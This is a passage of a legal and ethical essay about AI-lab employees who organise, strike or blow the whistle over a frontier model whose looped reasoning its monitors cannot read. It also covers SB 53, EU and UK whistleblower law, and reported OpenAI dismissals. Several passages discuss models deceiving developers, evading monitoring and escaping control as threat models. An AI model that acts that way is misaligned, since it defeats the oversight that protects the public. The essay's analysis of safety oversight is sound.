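The machinists walked out because they were cold, so their protest clearly concerned working conditions. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court considered how far section 7's protection extends. Workers at a Texas paper company wanted to hand out a newsletter that criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage and opposed adding a "right-to-work" law, which limits unions' power to collect fees, to the state constitution. The Court held that section 7 protects employees who try to improve their conditions *as employees* through politics as well as through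 their own employer. It added that some causes are too remote from employees' interests to be protected.

It is hard to say whether section 7 would protect a strike against the looped model. The dispute is about the engineers' daily work, since the company decides how to train its models and orders the engineers to do the training. But they object because the model may kill members of the public, and the Board has treated concern for other people as separate from concern over one's own working conditions. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), it held that section 7 did not protect two nursing-home employees who called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they were acting for the residents and not over their own conditions. On that reasoning, the engineers would probably lose.

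They might answer that a model that kills everyone would kill them too. Scott Alexander considers this answer in a November 2026 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, urging AI staff to organise, and he concedes that it probably fails. As he understands the law, a general catastrophe counts as a working condition only if it would damage conditions at work more than it would damage everything else. The Supreme Court has not set out a test in those words, but his conclusion fits both *Eastex* and the nursing-home ruling.

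The miners in *Gateway Coal* relied on Section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act, the rule on abnormally dangerous conditions. Engineers without a union contract have made no promise not to strike, but they could still use the section to argue that the company may not replace them permanently. However, the danger has to be "at the place of employment". The section could cover technicians who leave a data centre because its electrical system is about to explode, but it would not cover engineers who fear what a model will do to strangers after its release.

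### What the group may say in public

A group with a proper labour dispute can still lose its protection by attacking the company's product. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, who were in a contract dispute with the company handed out leaflets that mocked the station's programmes and did not mention the dispute. The company fired the technicians responsible, and the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals because the technicians had been disloyal.

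Mentioning the dispute doesn't always help. Workers at a group of Jimmy John's sandwich shops in Minnesota wanted paid sick leave, and their posters suggested that customers might be eating sandwiches made by people who were ill. In *MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB* (2017), an appeals court held that the company could fire the organisers for such a damaging attack on its food. If the three engineers told the public that their employer's model could kill people, a court might well rule the same way. They would be safer announcing only that they had stopped work and what they were demanding, and making any warnings about the product under whistleblowing laws.

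### The case for a safety union

Alexander thinks that AI staff hardly need the law to bargain, because skilled researchers are so scarce that a company would want to negotiate if a dozen of its top ones threatened to leave. He suggests an informal group, perhaps with a mild name such as "Research Council", instead of an officially recognised union. He adds that many safety demands are also workplace demands, such as whistleblower protection, audits and the staffing of safety teams. His favourite example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, because it would automate the researchers' own jobs.

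He is right that an employer may not fire staff for forming such a group or for planning demands about their conditions. Protection for whistleblowers is plainly a term of employment, and the fear of losing one's job to a machine is as closely tied to employees' interests as any concern. Outside audits of a model are much less closely tied to them. But a strike over jobs may not get the strikers what they want. The company could promise not to lay anyone off and continue training its models, which would meet the official demand but not address the concerns of strikers who feared a loss of control. If those strikers had never cared about the jobs, they would also have misled the colleagues who joined to protect them.

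Some of his other legal claims need correcting. He writes that a company can replace strikers and then fire them because their jobs are filled, but replaced strikers keep their claim to later vacancies. He doesn't mention partial strikes, though his example of OpenAI's researchers jointly refusing to build a looped model would probably be one. He also recommends that employees who trust their executives organise to give the company more options. They could, but executives who set up or paid for a council to discuss working conditions might break the Act's ban on employer-controlled unions.

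Alexander says employees can still strike over a safety issue that has no connection with the workplace, and would lose only their protection against dismissal. He doubts that a company would fire dozens of people it can hardly replace. That is plausible for dozens but less so for three, as OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October suggests. Researchers also won't always be scarce. Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, points out that they are working hard to automate themselves and will lose their leverage before anyone else if they succeed. If organising is justified, that is a reason to do it soon, but it doesn't help establish whether a particular model is dangerous.

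### Agreements between staff of rival companies

The engineer's managers may reply to all three that a rival will build the looped model if they don't. Alexander suggests that OpenAI's employee group could ask Anthropic's whether it would strike if Anthropic built such a model. If it said yes, neither company would have to fear that the other would race ahead. Executives can't easily make that deal themselves. According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI fear antitrust trouble if they agree between themselves to pause.

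Their fear is reasonable, because American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a poor defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code puts public safety first, banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this justification in 1978.

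Employees have more freedom to act together, because federal statutes exempt workers from antitrust law when they combine to protect their own interests. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court held that a union keeps this exemption as long as it acts in its self-interest and does not combine with "non-labor groups". In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), New York electricians lost the exemption because they had joined with manufacturers and contractors to keep outsiders' products off the market. Two groups of AI staff who each strike over their own conditions have a fair claim to the exemption. If they agree to stop a design because it endangers the public, their claim is weaker, since the exemption is for disputes about employment. If their executives quietly encourage the deal, which is when Alexander's plan would be most useful to the companies, the claim probably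 fails altogether.

He accepts that his example may be on the border of legality, and that it matters how much it looks like a tacit agreement between Altman and Amodei. He would welcome borderline cases anyway, because human-level AI could arrive before a lawsuit ended, and the suit would bring good publicity. An engineer who had to pay a lawyer in the meantime might not welcome one, especially since a private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times its losses. She also signed a confidentiality agreement that covers the design, so she could not describe it to Anthropic's staff to ask whether they would refuse to build it.

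Asking the government to act is one thing that employees of rival companies can safely do together. Courts do not treat a joint petition as an antitrust offence, even when the petitioners are competitors who would benefit from what they ask for.

### Protests against military work

AI staff have used their collective power mostly against military contracts. In March 2018 the public learned that Google was helping the Pentagon to analyse drone footage with AI through Project Maven. Some 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it, as Belfield recounts, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. JS Tan, co-author of a book on the tech workers' movement, tells Smith in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* that press exposure forced Google to concede. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*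 (2026) reports that Google's withdrawal set back the Pentagon's plans for military AI. By acting together, the employees had made themselves impossible for Google to replace, but the Pentagon could still turn to another company. Palantir took over the contract, according to Lovely.

The next large protest came on 16 April 2024, when employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract worth about $1.2 billion that Google and Amazon share with the Israeli government. Google fired about 28 people that week and more soon afterwards. The organisers put the total at about 50. HR NEWS reports that Google accused them of occupying work spaces and making colleagues feel unsafe, while some of those dismissed said that many had never entered the buildings. The workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, and no outcome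 has been publicly reported. Those who occupied offices have a difficult case, because the Supreme Court held in 1939 that an employer may dismiss workers who seize its property. All the dismissed workers also face the question in *Eastex*, because their complaint was about a customer rather than their own working conditions.

Letters have achieved less since then. In early 2026, nearly 1,000 Google employees and over 100 from OpenAI opposed the use of their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. In April, more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified work. Lovely notes that the deals went through anyway. According to Tan, tech executives had grown tired of staff telling them how to run their companies.

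### The union at Google DeepMind

Some of DeepMind's London staff turned to a union instead. Their campaign began in February 2025, after Google's parent company dropped a pledge not to use AI for weapons. In May 2026 newspapers reported that they had voted to unionise, with 98% in favour. Only members of the Communication Workers Union had voted, not DeepMind's employees in general (Fortune, 2026). The members wanted Google to stop the Israeli and American militaries from using its AI, restore the pledge and create an independent ethics body. They also wanted each employee to have a right to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

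Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). The talks failed. On 12 November the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order a ballot. A union officer said management had treated the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while a DeepMind spokesperson said the company had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of the union (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). By 1 December staff expected a vote soon. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts the size of the office at 1,200 people.

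Steinhorn reports management's legal argument that staff may bargain over holiday pay and hours but not over which technologies they work on. The argument is largely correct. When a union wins recognition through the Committee, a British employer must bargain with it only over pay, hours and holidays, though the two sides can agree to discuss more. British law also protects strikers only if their dispute is mainly about matters such as terms of employment, and an employer's choice of customers is not one of those matters.

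Asking for a right to refuse may avoid this problem. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a union threatened to stop the BBC from broadcasting the FA Cup Final to South Africa because of apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute, but Lord Denning suggested that it could have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. Lord Cross later warned in another case that a union can't turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute just by demanding a contract term. DeepMind's staff have the stronger argument as long as they really want the term, because being able to decline military projects would change an engineer's job even if Google kept every military contract.

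Some staff have discussed going further with a "research strike", in which they would stop working to improve Gemini, Google's main AI model. In the United States, staff who did this while still doing their other work for pay would probably be taking part in an unprotected partial strike.

Sofia Liguori, one of the organisers, spent three years at DeepMind using machine learning to route power through electrical grids. In February she helped to organise a demonstration outside the office. She resigned in October, with a letter to colleagues called "Stay Human", because she believed that Google was complicit in genocide in Gaza. Israel strongly denies committing genocide, and Google denies that its technology is being used to harm civilians. HR NEWS reports that Liguori considers talk of rogue models a distraction from what executives are choosing to do now, and that she regrets not having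 gone on strike. She also published her employment contract, which forbade her to disparage DeepMind for life. According to Steinhorn, the company is now looking to amend such clauses, so she may have won her former colleagues more freedom to criticise it.

### Groups worried about losing control

Staff who fear a loss of control over AI have organised more recently and have taken fewer risks. According to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, nearly half of those who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July 2026 worked at Anthropic, which endorsed the letter itself. Yet almost a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, so some employees evidently thought that expressing even an approved opinion might harm them. The signatories ran little antitrust risk because the letter was addressed to a government. It asked for tools to slow AI development, not for a pause, so no company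 had to give anything up.

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which wants to hold companies to their safety commitments, may ask for more. Alexander says it already supports interested employees and is studying other ways to organise. It has no publicly reported strikes or agreements. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States worry more about AI's threat to humanity than about military contracts, and that this might be enough to start a union movement there.

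Such a movement could adopt the DeepMind staff's most modest demand, a contractual right to decline work on grounds of conscience. A strike against the looped model would probably fall outside section 7, but this right is a term of employment, so the engineer and her two colleagues would have a much stronger claim to protection if they walked out to get it. If they won it, they could refuse to work on the looped model without losing their jobs, though the company could still give the work to the three colleagues who had not joined them.

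## Breaking confidentiality to warn outsiders

If the engineer refuses and the company assigns the looped model to a colleague, she may want to warn someone outside the company. She has already failed to persuade her managers. But her confidentiality agreement covers the design that frightens her, so she can hardly explain the danger without revealing something about the design.

Whistleblowing does not always breach a duty. An employee who reports a danger to the right official may be acting lawfully even if her contract forbids the disclosure, but she may lose her job and face a lawsuit if she gives the same information to a journalist.

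### De George's conditions

Richard De George set out the best-known conditions for whistleblowing in "Ethical Responsibilities of Engineers in Large Organizations" (1981) and refined them in his textbook *Business Ethics*. He was writing about the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In his view an employee *may* go public if the first three of these conditions hold, and *must* do so only if all five do:

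1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. She has reported the danger to her immediate superior and explained her moral concern.
3. If her superior does nothing effective, she has exhausted the company's internal procedures, up to the board if necessary.
4. She has documented evidence, or can get it, that would convince a reasonable and impartial observer that she is right about the danger.
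5. She has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

De George thought Ford's engineers had no duty to go public, since he did not believe that morality requires employees to be heroes.

The looped model does not clearly meet the first condition, because the engineer thinks there is only a 10% chance that it will kill people. A literal reading would forbid her to warn anyone about a one-in-ten chance of mass death, which can't be right, so the condition should cover serious risks as well as certain harms. She meets the second condition. She may not yet meet the third, because her managers have answered her but the board has not.

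De George asks for convincing evidence only when disclosure is a duty, which is odd. An employee with only a hunch would be permitted to publish her employer's secrets once she had written to the board without result. If acts that burden other people need better evidence, as the case for different standards of belief suggested, some version of his fourth condition, which requires convincing evidence, should apply to permission too.

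### Evidence of a harm that has not happened

Ford had crash-tested the Pinto, so an engineer there could have shown an outsider what happened to the fuel tank. But nobody has seen a looped model escape human control. Informed people can disagree about AI risk even after long argument, as they did in Karger's study, so a reasonable and impartial observer could read everything an AI engineer has and remain unconvinced.

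The observer also can't read all of the employee's evidence, because much of it is confidential. She would have to break confidentiality to find out whether her evidence was good enough to justify doing so. Some of the evidence she would need doesn't exist, because her managers turned down the planted-habit test, which is the nearest thing to a crash test for this model. If employees may warn outsiders only when they have proof, a company can keep them quiet by not running the tests.

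De George's condition is easier to meet if the observer doesn't have to accept the employee's forecast. Her memo and her managers' reply would show that the company is training a model whose reasoning its monitors can't read, that she proposed a test, and that the company declined to run it. An observer who thinks her 10% estimate is far too high could still agree that somebody should run the test.

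The evidence an employee needs before breaking confidentiality should also depend on whom she tells. A regulator can investigate in private and drop the matter if she is wrong, so evidence that would convince an impartial observer that an investigation is worthwhile seems enough. Newspaper readers can't investigate, so if she publishes, she is asking them to accept her conclusion and needs evidence that supports the conclusion itself.

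The fifth condition, that the employee have good reason to expect her warning to succeed, limits her duty to warn more than her permission to do so. Few outsiders can change what a frontier AI company trains, so she will rarely meet this condition. She may still be permitted to warn the authorities without being obliged to.

### Davis and complicity

The philosopher Michael Davis objected to theories of this kind in "Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing" (1996). These theories rest on a duty to prevent harm to others, but we usually think people owe strangers help only when it requires little sacrifice, and whistleblowers often lose their careers. Many whistleblowers also reveal fraud or deceit that threatens no serious physical harm. And most whistleblowers fail to prevent the harm they reveal, which makes it hard to justify whistleblowing as a way to prevent harm.

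Davis's example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Boisjoly argued against launching *Challenger* in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven, and he then gave the presidential commission evidence that his employer would have preferred him to withhold. Although his testimony couldn't save the crew, Davis thinks he had a duty to give it, because if he had kept quiet, his own work would have helped the company mislead the investigation.

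On Davis's theory, an employee must reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work for an organisation she joined voluntarily, and if she believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing. She must also believe that her work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks. Both beliefs must be justified and true. She does not have to show that speaking will prevent anything.

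This fits AI better in one respect. A company that exposes strangers to a one-in-ten chance of death without their consent arguably wrongs them even if nobody dies, just as the man with the revolver wrongs the stranger even if the chamber is empty. So the engineer doesn't need to prove that a disaster will happen, though she must still be right about the size of the risk. Her managers think it is tiny, so they will deny that they are wronging anyone.

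Her case for warning outsiders is stronger if the company has misled people. Suppose it tells the public that it can read the reasoning of every model it trains. That claim is already false, whatever the looped model later does, and she can document it. Both theories also apply more easily to a lie than to a forecast.

But Davis ties the duty to the employee's own contribution, which gives strange results. Under this theory, the colleague who now tunes the looped model has a clear duty to speak, while the engineer who refused has one only if her earlier work still helps the project. An accountant at the company who came across proof that the model was about to kill thousands of people would have no duty, although he plainly should have one. Since bystanders also owe the public something, complicity can explain only why the people who built a dangerous system owe more.

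### Revealing a danger and revealing a design

The engineer could warn an outsider that her company is training a model whose reasoning its monitors can't read, and that it has declined to test whether they would notice the model breaking rules. Or she could hand over the architecture itself, including how the layers loop and how the company made the training work. That would also serve as a warning, but it would give out instructions that her employer's rivals are best able to use.

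By her earlier figures, the opaque design raises the chance of a fatal loss of control from 4% to 10%. Suppose a warning that leaves out the design has a 3% chance of making the company switch to a readable model, which lowers the risk by 0.18 percentage points. Suppose publishing the design doubles that chance, because experts can check her claims, but also creates a 20% chance that a rival builds a looped model instead of a readable one. If the rival's model adds another six points of risk, the possible harm from the rival adds 1.2 points, while the company's possible switch removes only 0.36. Publishing the design would therefore raise the total risk by 0.84 points.

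Warning outsiders about a danger can't always be separated from revealing confidential technical information. If nobody outside knew that heavily looped models worked, even a vague warning would tell rivals that the approach was worth trying. Some dangers are also hard to assess without technical detail. An evaluator who knows only that a model is "opaque" can't design a good test for it. This is a reason to give details only to someone who needs them and can keep them private, rather than to post them online.

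### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and gives some AI employees a right to report dangers even when no law has been broken. Its main protection is for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

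Nobody yet knows how many employees this covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that most people whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but that a court could limit the term to a company's safety team, or even part of it. A researcher who tests monitors should qualify. The engineer tunes models, so she would have to argue that making a model behave safely is part of that job. Contractors are not covered, although companies often hire them to test models. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the removal of contractors from coverage among the bill's amendments.

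The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows either a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. She doesn't have to be right. But according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

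- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The engineer's fear fits this definition well. An agent that breaks into a power system on its own initiative would be carrying out a cyberattack without oversight, and the definition covers risks from *developing* a model as well as from releasing it. But she would need to explain how a single incident could hurt more than 50 people. If she expects the agent to break into one hospital after another over a year, with a few deaths each time, a court might find that no single incident is large enough. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not count, whereas in New York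 a danger to one person can be enough.

A covered employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. She does not have to try the company first. The list does not include journalists, outside evaluators, foreign regulators, or California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports of safety incidents and must also accept incident reports from the public.

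Employees outside the covered group can still rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code when they report suspected violations of law to a government agency. SB 53 has given them more violations to report, including materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the engineer's company broke a promise in its safety framework to test its monitors, she could report that whether or not she is a covered employee. But an exception in section 1102.5 lets employers act against staff who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets, so she would be safer describing the broken promise without revealing the design.

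An employer may not use a contract or policy to stop a covered employee from making a protected report. An employee who faces retaliation can seek an injunction and recover her legal costs if she wins. The burden of proof shifts to the employer in the same way as under section 1102.5. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, a negligible sum for a frontier company.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share summaries of the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes an exception for any officer or director whom the report accuses. Employers must send employees a written notice of these rights every year and ask them to acknowledge it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees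 in the AI Sector* (2025). An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation applies only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If her belief is sincere but poorly supported and her name comes out, SB 53 may not protect her.

The larger weakness is that the engineer might report, keep her job, and still see the looped model go ahead. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company is endangering people lawfully. No federal body has established authority over such risks either.

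### Trade secrets and misled investors

Federal law also protects people from trade-secret lawsuits. Under 18 USC 1833(b), which Congress added in 2016, nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A person may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. The immunity covers contractors as well as employees. Employers must mention it in their confidentiality agreements, or they can't recover some damages if they later sue.

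The federal immunity covers suspected violations of law, but SB 53 also lets a covered employee tell the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, and it bars her employer from punishing her for doing so. If her report of such a risk includes the architecture, the federal immunity doesn't clearly apply, and no court has decided whether the company could sue her for disclosing the secret. She is mostly protected from such a suit if she also reasonably suspects that the company has broken its safety framework.

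The statute also doesn't excuse unlawful ways of getting information, and an employee who takes more than she needs may not be able to use its immunity to get a lawsuit dismissed early. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee carried boxes of documents out of an insurance company's office and gave them to his lawyer. He claimed the immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's claim because the facts did not yet show what he meant to do with all the documents.

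Securities law offers another route, because lying to investors about a model's safety may be a securities violation, although a dangerous model is not one in itself. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements could penalise staff who took concerns to federal regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protects employees' right to raise issues with any government agency (Portland Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff*, 2024). The Commission bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations to it. At companies with publicly traded shares, which have included Anthropic since November, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a fraud on shareholders.

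These laws do not protect disclosures to the press. *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) concerned two auditors whom Boeing fired after they talked to a Seattle newspaper about their concerns with the company's internal controls. The federal appeals court that covers California held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect them because it covers only reports to federal agencies, Congress and supervisors.

### Europe and Britain

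The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects more people and gives them more choice about whom to tell. It covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. To be protected, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach. She can report inside the company or go straight to an authority.

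The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that arise during development. An engineer in the EU could argue that a company which refuses to test its monitors has not properly assessed the risk of an opaque model. Her managers would reply that they considered the risk and chose other safeguards. If she reasonably believes that this falls short of what the act requires, the directive can protect her even if she turns out to be wrong. It also covers potential breaches, but only those that are very likely to occur.

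The directive sets stricter conditions for going public. It protects someone who has already reported to an authority and seen no appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months. She can skip that step in the cases that OpenAI's European appendix describes, including an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach effectively. A risk of irreversible damage can count as such a danger. Human extinction would be irreversible, but she would still need reasonable grounds for linking it to a *breach* of the act, and the danger is hard to call imminent when the model has months of training ahead.

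If she meets these conditions and reasonably believes that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, she is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret. Because the disclosure must be necessary, the difference between revealing a danger and revealing a design matters again here. She may have to tell the authority that the model loops its layers, but she would struggle to show that a newspaper needed such design details.

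British law's wording about endangered health or safety can already cover the engineer's fear without a list of reportable AI offences. After *Babula*, her belief need only be reasonable. She can report to her employer or to a regulator on an official list without meeting the stricter conditions for reporting to other outsiders. The list assigns regulators by subject, and none is responsible for advanced AI in general, so she might have to report to the Health and Safety Executive, whose remit includes risks to the public from work activities.

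The engineer has already raised the matter with her employer, so she can go to a journalist or an evaluator if she reasonably believes the allegations are substantially true and isn't acting for personal gain. The disclosure must also be reasonable in all the circumstances, and a tribunal will consider who received it, how serious the danger is and how the employer responded. If the failure is exceptionally serious, she doesn't need to have raised it internally first. A confidentiality clause is void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure, but a tribunal could easily find it reasonable to tell a reporter about the missing test and unreasonable to give him the architecture.

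The European Court of Human Rights has protected even a leak of confidential documents to the press. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), Luxembourg's courts had fined an employee of the accountancy firm PwC €1,000 for giving a journalist 16 documents about the tax affairs of multinational companies. The Court held that the public interest in the information outweighed the harm to his employer and its clients. It considered whether the documents were authentic, whether he had acted in good faith and how severe the penalty was. A leaker who warns of a future disaster cannot document it in advance, so the Court would have to weigh the employer's certain loss against a disputed forecast.

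### Whom to tell

These laws don't always protect the engineer if she reports to the outsider who could do the most. Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can demand information from a developer and test the model itself, which is close to what she wants. But if she works in California, SB 53 doesn't protect a report to a foreign regulator, and the federal trade-secret immunity covers only disclosures to American officials.

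| Recipient | What the recipient can do | Protection in California | Protection in the EU and Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator or Attorney General | Investigate in private; in the EU, also test the model | Good for covered employees; others must suspect a violation of law | Good, if the report fits the statute |
| Outside evaluator | Judge the technical claim and advise | None under SB 53 | In Britain, if the choice was reasonable; unclear in the EU |
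| Journalist | Check the story, question the company and put pressure on it | None under SB 53 or Sarbanes-Oxley | Possible under strict conditions |
| Everyone | Press for new laws or stop buying the product | None under SB 53 or Sarbanes-Oxley | Possible under strict conditions |

An outside evaluator such as METR is probably the best judge of whether the engineer is right. If her company has authorised her to talk to the evaluator's staff, she doesn't breach confidentiality by doing so within the limits it has set. If she goes beyond those limits, she has no statutory protection in California, and she may damage an arrangement that depends on trust, since a company that suspects its evaluators of collecting secrets will show them less. But if companies decide which subjects evaluators may discuss, as Anthropic has with architectures, the evaluators may never learn about the most important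 danger. Evaluators have little protection themselves. According to the Institute for Law & AI, SB 53 doesn't shield them from retaliation if they report what they find.

A journalist can compare an employee's account with other people's and ask the company for a reply before publishing, so giving information to a newspaper is more careful than posting it on social media. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Congress and *The Wall Street Journal*. The documents showed what Facebook's researchers had found about its effects on users, so she could reveal the harm without publishing the site's code. An AI employee whose evidence consists of test results is in a similar position. The case of the looped model is harder, because the harmful feature and the trade secret are nearly the same thing.

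Going to the press makes most sense when the authorities have had the evidence and done nothing, or when the company has deceived them. The engineer hasn't yet contacted the Attorney General. His weak powers are a reason to campaign for better laws, which she can do without revealing anything. If he declines to act, they also give her some reason to go further, but even then she could publish the warning without the design.

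### Congress and the states

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would close several of these gaps. It would protect employees, former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. It has no threshold of 50 deaths, and it applies whether or not safety is part of someone's job. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or their own managers. Someone whose employer retaliated could be reinstated and receive twice the lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration first. The bill still would not cover evaluators or disclosures to the press.

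Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, introduced the bill in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), he tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take their seats in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

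Other federal proposals could weaken SB 53. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered onerous (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would bar states from setting their own requirements for AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names SB 53 as one of the laws the bill targets and lists no section on whistleblowers. An earlier draft of the bill included whistleblower protections similar to the states', according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

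If that version passed, California could argue that its ban on retaliation survived because it regulates employment, not transparency. Employees could still report a catastrophic danger, but their right to report violations of SB 53 would mean little if Congress had overridden the law's rules for companies. Anthropic's draft federal bill would also have stopped states from requiring safety plans and incident reports, according to the podcast host Wiblin, who says the company has since promised to rewrite that part.

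The threat to SB 53 has receded since Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. SB 53 remains in force for now.

### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, so there may have been no breach to justify, although people often cite them as safety researchers who leaked to warn the world.

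Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others argued in a 2025 paper that developers should preserve the ability to read a model's chain of thought. Balesni and Korbak led the paper before they joined OpenAI. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would destroy this ability. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel whose members included the chief scientist, and by August he and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed their proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

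Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which Greenblatt worked on for METR. He says he and Greenblatt communicated on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set messages to disappear in their chats with the suspected recipient. Balesni says investigators named this person as Greenblatt. A week later, according to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

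OpenAI has said little about what the three researchers did. In a statement on 9 October, it said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it had found a serious breach of trust beyond anything in the letter they had published the day before. The full text appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI also said it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that, according to OpenAI, the three had violated policies more than once and in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

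The researchers give a different account of each dismissal. Korbak wrote that a manager told him the reason was the way he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job", as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents. Balesni says he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it at once. OpenAI has since said that the access itself was not the problem.

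In their joint letter, the fired OpenAI safety researchers denied being The Information's source and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Greenblatt also denies leaking anything to The Information.

Nobody disputes that the three researchers worked on safety, that they had argued inside OpenAI for keeping models readable, or that talking to outsiders was part of Korbak's job. OpenAI acknowledges that it fired them after a leak investigation. It says that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings. Korbak replies that disappearing messages are ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI has not publicly said what information it believes they shared, who received it, or which policy they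 allegedly broke, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation.

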